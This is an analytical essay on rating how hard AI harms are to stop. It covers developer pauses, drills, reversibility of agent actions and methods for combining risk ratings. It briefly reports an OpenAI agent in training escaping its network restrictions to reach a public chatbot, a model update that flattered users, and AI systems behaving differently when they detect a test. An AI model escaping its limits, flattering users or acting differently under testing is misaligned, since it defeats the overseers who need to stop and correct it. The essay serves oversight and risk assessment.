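Suppose a letting agency's AI has begun sending eviction notices to tenants who have paid their rent. Switching it off would spare the tenants €2 million in losses but cost the agency €300,000 in business. The agency expects to pay compensation for only 10% of the tenants' losses, so switching the AI off would save it €200,000. That is less than the business it would lose, so it leaves the AI running. If a court made the agency pay half the tenants' losses, switching the AI off would save it €1 million, and it would do so.

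Competition raises *C*, because a company that stops may lose customers to a rival that hasn't. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by continuing, whatever the others do, though all would prefer to stop together.

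Companies do sometimes stop alone, however, as OpenAI and Anthropic did three times in the following months:

| Stop | What it covered | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs and evaluations | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | 11 days |
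| Anthropic, announced November 2026 | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model | Research and the sale of current models | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's August pause followed the Hugging Face breach and concerns about Astra's hacking abilities. TechSpot reports that the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and suspended research in which frontier models could run code or reach the internet. Some of that research soon resumed under tighter controls. Just over a week before the announcement, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against AI companies that failed to slow down, so OpenAI may have had political as well as technical reasons to pause.

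The September pause began after an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI stopped the affected run, then extended the pause to other work with its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. OpenAI later wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on 1 October. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face breach had not been enough.

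These pauses are good evidence that a developer will interrupt its own research after an embarrassing failure, but weaker evidence that it would withdraw a popular product. OpenAI's customers could keep using the models they already had, so the company gave up time and computing power but little immediate revenue. It would also have borne much of the harm from another escape, through lost reputation and perhaps new laws.

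### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

Anthropic's delay is a stronger sign of willingness in one respect, because no incident prompted it. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. It also moved more than 100 technical staff away from work on more capable models. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (passage of his essay reposted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

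Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and found, as a median estimate, that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They think the model slightly understates the effect. The effect is presumably small because Anthropic's research continues, so the postponed run can start in January with better methods.

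Amodei and the forecasters could both be right, since Amodei was describing what Anthropic gives up and the forecasters were estimating how much later the danger arrives. A rater needs the length of the delay to judge the stop itself, and what Anthropic gives up to judge whether anyone will repeat it. By the forecasters' measure, another of Anthropic's steps matters more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make later models more capable. The forecasters estimate that if Anthropic did this with every model, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all office work about four weeks later.

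They would prefer a much longer pause, so a reader should be a little cautious about their low estimate. But Amodei doesn't claim that the delay will hold back dangerous capabilities for long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A rater can't count on that promise without knowing what evidence would convince the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) about the earlier slowdowns. He asked for predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

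### A withdrawal that users reversed

A responder also has to keep the system off. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, including some who treated GPT-4o as a companion. Within a day Sam Altman, the chief executive, promised to restore it for paying subscribers, and within a week it was on their menus by default. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

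OpenAI removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, and might have held out longer against the protests if its aim had been to stop a serious harm. But users attached to a model will miss it whatever the reason for its removal, and they may not believe that it was dangerous. OpenAI had more success with a smaller stop in April 2025, when it restored the previous version of GPT-4o a few days after releasing an update that made the model flatter its users. Users lost very little, so OpenAI had no reason to reverse the decision.

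To test willingness, a rater can look for a time when the responder accepted similar losses from a stop, and check how long the stop lasted. If there is no such precedent, the next best evidence is a rule that fixes the decision in advance, such as a stock exchange's circuit breaker. A general promise to put safety first is much weaker evidence, because it is unclear what it commits the responder to do in a particular case.

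### Dependence on the system

Stopping an AI system can become more expensive even if its off switch stays the same. Suppose a port uses an AI system to plan where its cranes put containers, and the system starts placing dangerous chemicals side by side. Leaving it on until the supplier repairs it would cause an expected €3 million of damage. In the first year, the port's planners can take over within four hours. An idle port loses €200,000 an hour, so stopping the system costs €800,000 and is worth it. Five years later the planners have left, so the port would be idle for the 48 hours the repair takes. Stopping the system would now cost €9.6 million, so the harbour master leaves it on.

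At that point the port can also no longer credibly threaten to switch the system off, even though it still has every legal right to do so. A supplier who knows that the port can't manage without the system for an afternoon has less reason to hurry with repairs or keep prices down.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of argument to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, refuse orders or vote for someone else. If AI does more of this work, people lose that leverage even if no AI system seizes power. For example, a government that raises most of its money from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper.

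Losses in one area also make it harder for people to resist losses in another. Companies that earn their money through AI can lobby for laws that favour more AI, and a public that gets its news and companionship from AI may not object. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in a permanent, and therefore catastrophic, loss of human influence. A rater would find almost no natural stopping point, because each company that replaces its staff makes a sensible decision and one that refuses loses business to its competitors. Halting any single system therefore barely slows the process and puts whoever does it at a disadvantage.

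Kulveit and colleagues' argument is speculative, and its weakest step is from dependence to permanent disempowerment. People who still own the AI systems and vote could tax them, restrict them or hire people again, and AI advisers might help them notice the problem early. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing over decisions is not yet disempowerment if people keep a realistic way to take them back. They count disempowerment as permanent only when no such way remains, and point out that a long period without recovery doesn't prove that none remains. The argument is therefore stronger as a reason to measure dependence now than as a forecast.

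Sienicki and Sienicki also analyse why an off switch may not be enough. Trusting one, they write, means assuming that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach and interrupt it without causing a greater hazard. Tracing can be the hard part when several organisations are involved. Suppose a hospital's AI writes job records for its nurses, another firm's AI misreads those records when it calculates credit scores, and a bank's AI refuses the nurses mortgages because of the scores. All three systems have off switches, but the nurses don't know which one to complain about, and to each owner, their own system seems to work.

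Sienicki and Sienicki list six influences on people's capacity to interrupt such a process. The first three are the abilities to observe what it does, locate its source and isolate the relevant parts. The fourth is whether someone has effective authority. The last two, how much important work depends on the system and whether an independent fallback exists, largely determine whether anyone will be willing to interrupt it. The list has no weights or measurements, so it works as a set of questions and can't produce a score. It also shows why spare capacity can help or hinder a shutdown. Extra copies of a system may keep a service running, but if they share the fault, the responder has more to switch off.

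### When people accept the cost

People do use very costly stops when the danger is plain, which counts against the argument from dependence. The order of June 2026 cut off all customers of a company worth nearly $1 trillion from its best models in an evening. In aviation, after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, the US regulator estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. After another crash killed 157 people in March 2019, regulators around the world grounded the whole fleet within three days. The US grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion.

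After the October crash, the regulator had the ability and the authority to ground the aircraft, and it had an estimate of the danger, but it wasn't willing to act until the danger was obvious to everybody. So this reply works well for sudden, visible harms, although people may die during the delay. It does little to answer Kulveit and colleagues, because a gradual loss of influence may never produce anything as unmistakable as a second crash.

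Fallbacks arranged in advance are a better answer to dependence because they make stopping less disruptive. When Willison's script lost access to Fable, the error message recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not cover. Many customers could presumably carry on with somewhat worse results, which made the 19 days easier to bear. But both models came from Anthropic, so an order against the whole company would have removed the fallback too. Sienicki and Sienicki ask that a fallback be independent of the failure it is meant to cover.

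A fallback costs money every year, even when nobody needs it. Suppose the port had spent €300,000 a year, or €1.5 million over five years, to keep two planners in practice and its old software running, and had switched the AI off for one shift each month to check that the planners could cope. It could then have stopped the faulty system for €800,000 instead of accepting €3 million of damage. That would have saved €2.2 million, so a single fault in those five years would have repaid the expense.

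## Combining stoppability with magnitude

The main objection to rating how hard a harm is to stop separately from its size is that this counts the same thing twice. Suppose a bank expects AI agents to steal $20 million through fraud before staff freeze the accounts. The freeze already limits that estimate to $20 million. If the bank then ranks the fraud lower because it is easy to stop, it counts the freeze twice.

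The objection is correct if magnitude means the damage a harm will actually do. A separate stoppability rating adds information only if magnitude means the damage the harm would do if nobody interrupted it. The bank would then record two figures for the fraud, perhaps $1 billion if it runs its course and $20 million if staff cut it short, so readers could see that preventing $980 million in losses depends on the freeze.

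Estimating the unstopped course takes some care, because some things will limit the fraud whatever the bank does. For example, customers will change their passwords, and the agents will run out of easy victims. A workable rule is to leave out only the response the rating is about and keep everything that would happen anyway. A rater who also left out the customers' precautions would overstate the unstopped cost, and therefore the value of the freeze.

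One argument for a single figure is that a good estimate already lists its assumptions, including the assumed response. A stoppability rating does little more than write that assumption down where other people can check it. But estimates often leave it out, as the Delphi study of AI risks did.

### Two harms and an unreliable stop

Harm A is the fraud, which costs $10 million an hour and would run for 100 hours, though the bank can stop it in two with a freeze. Harm B is a leak of trade secrets that costs a company $200 million at once. A would cost five times as much as B if nobody stopped it, but a tenth as much if the freeze worked.

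The freeze may not work, however. If it fails with probability *p*, and a failure means that the fraud runs its full course, then

expected cost of A = (1 − *p*) × $20 million + *p* × $1 billion

This equals B's $200 million when *p* is 180/980, or about 18%. Two raters who agree on everything else about the harms can therefore rank them differently. If one thinks the freeze has a 10% chance of failing, that rater gets $118 million for A and ranks B first. If the other thinks the chance is 25%, that rater gets $265 million for A and ranks A first.

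The ranking also depends on how long the freeze takes. If it took 10 hours, the two harms would be equal at a failure rate of 11%. If it took 20 hours, A would equal B even if the freeze never failed.

A harm may still be cut short after the first attempt to stop it fails, because somebody may try again, as happened when OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed. Suppose the bank has a slower backup that always ends the fraud after 24 hours, when it has cost $240 million. A then ranks below B unless the freeze fails more than 82% of the time. If the freeze fails one time in four, the backup cuts A's expected cost from $265 million to $75 million. Without the backup, a freeze that fails only one time in ten would cut it to $118 million.

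### Four ways to combine the ratings

The first way is to calculate a single expected loss, as in the sum above. The result is in money, so a company can compare it directly with the price of a safeguard, and the calculation needs no arbitrary weights. Banks have long done this with loans, multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults by the amount outstanding and the share they would not recover. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, adapt the formula to AI agents. They multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by the agent's "blast radius", or how much the agent can reach. Severity already includes how far the loss can be recovered, so a user of their formula should not discount reversible harms again. They call all their figures illustrative and consider estimating real ones the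 central unsolved problem.

An average can also obscure a rare but very large loss. When the freeze fails 18% of the time, A and B have the same expected cost, but A sometimes costs $1 billion and B never costs more than $200 million. Nagaraj and Lee therefore set limits on the average loss in the worst cases. If the bank averages only the worst tenth of outcomes, A matches B at a failure rate of 1.8% instead of 18%, because failures make up a much larger share of those outcomes. A bank that could not survive a $1 billion loss should probably use the stricter measure.

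The second way is a two-axis grid, with unstopped magnitude on one axis and time to stop on the other. Its advantage is that A and B land in different places, which call for different responses. The bank should keep testing its freeze, while the company with the trade secrets can only try to prevent the leak. But a grid doesn't rank the two harms unless somebody colours the cells, and people often do that badly. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, summarises a review of 30 oil-industry papers that recommended these coloured grids, called risk matrices. Known defects include inconsistent rules for which risks are acceptable, a tendency for ratings to bunch in the middle, and "range compression", in which very different risks share a cell. A band from $100 million to $1 billion, for instance, would group B with a harm four times its size.

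*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such grids help readers. In two randomised online experiments with 2,699 participants, a matrix was not always better than plain text, but people understood it better when the labels rose in multiples instead of equal steps. For AI harms, one axis could therefore be labelled $1 million, $10 million and $100 million, and the other a minute, an hour and a day, instead of "low", "medium" and "high".

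The third way is to rate each harm from 1 to 5 for magnitude and from 1 to 5 for difficulty of stopping, then multiply the two scores. This is quick, needs no dollar figures, and at least includes difficulty in the ranking. But the results can be absurd. Harm A might score 5 (5 × 1), the same as a nuisance program on home routers that nobody can get rid of (1 × 5).

Car manufacturers had this problem with a similar method. To find weak points in a product, engineers scored each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it was to detect before shipment, then multiplied the three scores. Quality Digest (2020) compares two faults that both score 240. One is almost always caught in the factory but can kill customers if it reaches them (10 × 8 × 3), and the other nearly always reaches customers but is a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10). The old method dealt with this by requiring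 attention to any fault with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its combined score. A newer handbook from American and German industry associations replaced the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight.

Multiplying the scores doesn't work because they are only ranks. If each step on both scales stood for a tenfold increase, a rater would have to add the scores to put harms in the right order. Multiplying real quantities does work. For example, if 2% of a $1 billion fraud happens before the freeze, the loss is $20 million.

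Louis Anthony Cox showed that the ranks in a risk matrix can mislead even without multiplication. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both get the highest rating for frequency, so the larger spill is rated the higher risk, even though the small spills add up to about 52 pounds a week. Cox also found that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when its two ratings tend to move in opposite directions. That could easily happen with magnitude and difficulty of stopping, because companies have the most reason to build good off switches for the systems that could do the most damage.

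The fourth way is a gate, such as OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Another gate might forbid a company to run any system that could do more than $100 million of damage unless a tested stop would keep the damage below that. A gate is easy to apply because nobody has to know whether the failure rate is 3% or 4%, and hard to argue away because a company can't offset an unstoppable disaster against a year of good profits. But the $100 million gate would apply to a harm of $101 million and not to one of $99 million, which gives people a reason to estimate $99 million. A gate can also be redundant. In Nagaraj and Lee's worked example, the limit on average loss in the worst cases already required so much prevention that a separate hard limit on catastrophes changed nothing, though they note that other numbers could reverse this.

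Here is how the methods treat the two harms if the freeze fails one time in ten:

| Method | Harm A | Harm B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $118 million | $200 million | B first |
| Average of the worst tenth | $1 billion | $200 million | A first |
| Grid | $1 billion, two hours to stop | $200 million, no time to stop | No ranking |
| Multiplied scores | 5 × 1 = 5 | 4 × 5 = 20 | B first, by a meaningless factor of four |
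| Gate at $100 million | Allowed only with a tested stop | Forbidden without prevention | Different duties |

The methods suit different decisions. A gate is suited to deciding whether to deploy a system at all, and expected loss to dividing a safety budget among the harms that remain. A grid is a reasonable way to show the result to a board. Multiplied scores offer little once someone has estimated the dollars and the hours.

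### Extra weight for irreversible loss

If two harms have the same size and stopping time but only one can be undone, giving the irreversible one more weight may again lead to double counting. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that irreversibility is often already part of a harm's seriousness. For example, pollution that kills 200 people is worse than pollution that makes 200 people ill, but an estimate of magnitude that distinguishes deaths from illnesses already includes that difference, so a further penalty for irreversibility would count it twice.

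A better argument for extra weight concerns the decision that might cause the loss. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to log a virgin redwood forest when nobody yet knows how much it is worth. Suppose logging would bring in $100 million. The standing forest will turn out to be worth either $180 million, with a probability of 40%, or $40 million, with a probability of 60%. Its expected value is $96 million, so an owner who must decide today should log it.

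Now suppose that a one-year survey would reveal the forest's true value. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it is worth $180 million and log it if it is worth $40 million. The expected result is 0.4 × $180 million + 0.6 × $100 million, or $132 million. The chance to wait is worth $32 million, which economists call option value:

option value = expected value of the better choice − value of the choice with the better expectation

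An owner who logs today gives up that $32 million in option value, so logging has to be worth more than a simple comparison suggests. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) explains that this does not depend on the owner disliking risk. Option value is never negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it. But it exists only if waiting brings information and the owner can postpone the decision. Waiting may also cost something, and if it costs more than $32 million, the owner should log now.

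A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights is in a similar position. It can keep them now and publish them next year, but it can't take them back once they are published. If tests over the next few months could show whether the model helps people build weapons, the developer has a reason to wait beyond the expected harm. If nobody plans any tests, waiting has no option value. The argument also supports using reversible stops. A team that pauses a suspicious agent for ten minutes can restart it, but if the team lets the agent run, it may lose the chance to prevent the damage.

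How large this extra weight should be is unclear. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* found few estimates from practice. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value of waiting a year to learn more came to over three quarters of what they would pay for the improvement. These results differ too much to give raters a standard multiplier.

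It is also hard to decide which losses are irreversible. Sunstein observes that in one sense they all are, since someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis never gets that afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but nobody takes special precautions against it. In most real cases, irreversibility is a matter of degree, measured by how much restoration would cost, and it depends on how the loss is described. A felled forest can grow back, but not with the same trees. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) also counts a loss as irreparable if it can be remedied only in part and the remedy is not enough, so someone has to decide what is enough.

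Either option in a decision can also cause an irreversible loss. Sunstein's example is that cutting fossil fuel use may increase the use of nuclear power, which has irreversible risks of its own. Similarly, abruptly shutting down a glassworks to stop an intruder in its control system would wreck the furnace for good. A rule that always favours avoiding the irreversible loss can't settle such cases.

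Sunstein describes a second idea people may have in mind, that some losses are different in kind from money. Someone who mourns an extinct species does not think of the loss as a sum of money, and the same could be said of a patient whose psychiatric records are on the internet. This idea doesn't justify any particular premium, but it is a reason to describe such a loss in words next to the dollar figure. Otherwise, a rating is more useful if the rater replaces "irreversible" with what someone would have to restore, who could do it, by when and at what cost.

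### How well people and tools rate reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tried to classify the actions of AI agents by how far someone could undo them. They built a registry of 536 software tools that agents can use and put each tool in one of five classes:

- R0: the action changes nothing.
- R1: whoever took the action can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change.
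- R2: a further action can make up for it at a known, limited cost.
- R3: recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
- R4: nobody can recall the effect or compensate for it.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools from all five classes and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher (less reversible) and six were lower.

The 51% figure doesn't measure accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be correct. The registry's labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with the help of AI. Sufi, a coauthor, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Nobody else rated the sample, so the figure also doesn't show how often two people would agree. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge all of these limitations.

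The direction of the differences is more informative. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry put in R1, yet Sufi placed only two in that class. Some of the disagreement was over scope. If an agent edits a shared calendar and the software notifies a client, one rater may consider only the calendar entry, which is easy to restore, while another considers what the client has read. Raters need a rule for such side effects before anyone can measure their agreement.

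Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing works, and these results are firmer. They had an agent edit a file and then restored the saved original. This worked perfectly if nobody else had edited the file since. In all eight tests in which someone had, restoring the original erased the later work. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work when the edits were in different paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. A check that only compared the database with its starting state would not have detected this loss, because the two matched exactly.

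The tests show that a tool's name is not enough for a rating. When someone closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, two browsers restored the text along with the tab and a third did not. The tests were small and the researchers chose cases likely to cause trouble, so the results don't show how often undoing fails in ordinary use.

Shang and colleagues instead used reversibility as one of six features that they varied in test scenarios for AI agents. Panels of AI models checked that each rewritten scenario changed only the intended feature. This suggests that AI models can tell a more reversible version of a scenario from a less reversible one, which is easier than placing a single case on a scale. When people labelled 84 of the agents' actions, they agreed with one another 89% of the time, but they were judging whether the actions were safe. No one in either project estimated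 a stopping time, so we don't know how closely raters would agree on one.

### Harms that only prevention can reduce

For some harms, the rating matters less than the fact that no response will help. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this. Suppose an agent might take an action that costs at least *L*, that this happens with probability *p*, and that a company wants to limit its average loss in the worst share *w* of cases. If nobody can catch the action in time or undo it, that average is at least

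*L* × *p* / *w*

as long as *p* is smaller than *w*. If the result is above the company's limit, it can't get below the limit by improving its monitoring or its backups. It has to make the action impossible or less likely, for example by never giving the agent permission to make payments to new accounts. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, *L* is $50,000, *p* is about 0.6%, *w* is 1% and the limit is $2,500. The average loss in the worst cases is then at least $29,700 or so, about twelve times the limit. A designer can do this sum before anybody builds the agent.

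The proof depends heavily on the assumption that review can't block the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review blocks it with probability *q*, the minimum shrinks by a factor of 1 − *q*. If *q* is 95%, the minimum is about $1,500, which is below the limit, so the calculation no longer proves that the company needs another form of prevention. They describe their result as a claim about how a particular system's controls are arranged, and somebody has to defend that claim for each system.

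The result also applies to a single irreversible act, such as a payment that nobody can recall, but not to a series of irreversible losses that someone could cut short. With the hospital software that sets doses too high, for example, a pharmacist who notices in the first month spares almost everyone. Monitoring is therefore still very useful against such a series, and a rater who wrote the harm off as irreversible would miss that.

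### Common errors and how drills correct them

Most errors in a stoppability rating leave some trace in the rating itself:

| Error | Sign | What a drill can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on an untested stop | The rating names a stop but not the date when someone last used it | Whether the stop works and what else it shuts down |
| Using the best-case response time | The time is a target, or comes from the fastest past case | How long the stop takes at night or with the usual person away |
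| Confusing halting with repair | One figure covers both, or the harm counts as over once the system is off | How long the harm continues after the halt, and whether anyone can restore what was lost |
| Never revising the rating | The rating is older than the current model, tools or staff | Whether the earlier result still holds |
| Weakening prevention because a stop exists | Someone cites the rating as a reason to drop a check | How often the stop fails, and so how much prevention it can replace |

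Four of these make a harm look easier to stop than it is. Confusing halting with repair can make a harm look either easier or harder to stop, because a rater may also call a harm unstoppable when it can be stopped but not undone.

Assuming the best case can greatly understate a harm even when the best case is common. Suppose the bank's two-hour freeze is typical of weekdays, but at weekends it takes 20 hours to find someone who can order it. If the fraud is equally likely to start on any day, the average delay is just over seven hours, and when the freeze works, A costs an average of $71 million rather than $20 million.

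Weaker prevention can do more damage than all the rest. Suppose that without a freeze, the bank's checks on new accounts hold the chance of harm A to 2% a year, for an expected loss of $20 million a year. The bank then builds the freeze, feels safer and relaxes the checks, and the chance rises to 10%. If the freeze fails one time in four, the expected loss is 10% of $265 million, or $26.5 million a year, which is more than before the bank paid for the freeze. If the bank had kept the checks strict, the same freeze would have cut the expected loss to $5.3 million a year.

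A drill rehearses stopping the harm and replaces these guesses with measurements. The most useful drills start with a harmless version of the harm. For example, a colleague from outside the response team could start moving test money through dummy accounts at an unannounced hour, and time the response from the first transfer so that the result includes detection. The drill should end when the last transfer stops. Staff can then try to restore the accounts and check that they haven't erased any genuine payments made in the meantime, a step that Waghmare and Sufi's file tests show is necessary.

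Showing that a stop is reliable takes many drills. If the freeze works in all of five drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. To be confident that the rate is below 18%, the point at which A and B change places, the bank would need 15 successes in a row. (With *n* successes and no failures, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).) A single failure is more informative, since it usually reveals something that staff can repair. Most companies won't hold 15 full drills a year, but they can test the parts separately, for instance by checking every week that the freeze command works and twice a year that somebody will give the order.

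The calculation assumes that real incidents resemble drills, but a real attacker may disable the alarm first, and staff who know a drill is coming will respond faster than usual. Nagaraj and Lee also raise a problem specific to AI systems, which may behave differently when they detect a test. An agent that halts in an obvious drill may not halt in real use, so the drill should look as much like ordinary work as possible. They also recommend that the testers be independent of the team deploying the agent and have the authority to block deployment, since a team that wants to launch has little reason to look hard for failures.

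Drills have to be repeated because their results go out of date. Nagaraj and Lee propose that a company repeat its validation whenever the underlying model changes, because an update can simultaneously alter how often an agent does harm, how much it can reach and how much of the loss anyone can recover. Waghmare and Sufi likewise warn that their records can go out of date when tools or their settings change. For the bank, a usable entry for harm A might read: "$1 billion unstopped; $71 million if the fraud desk freezes the accounts, seven hours on average; no failures in 15 drills, the last on 3 November; repeat after any change of model, payment system or on-call staff."
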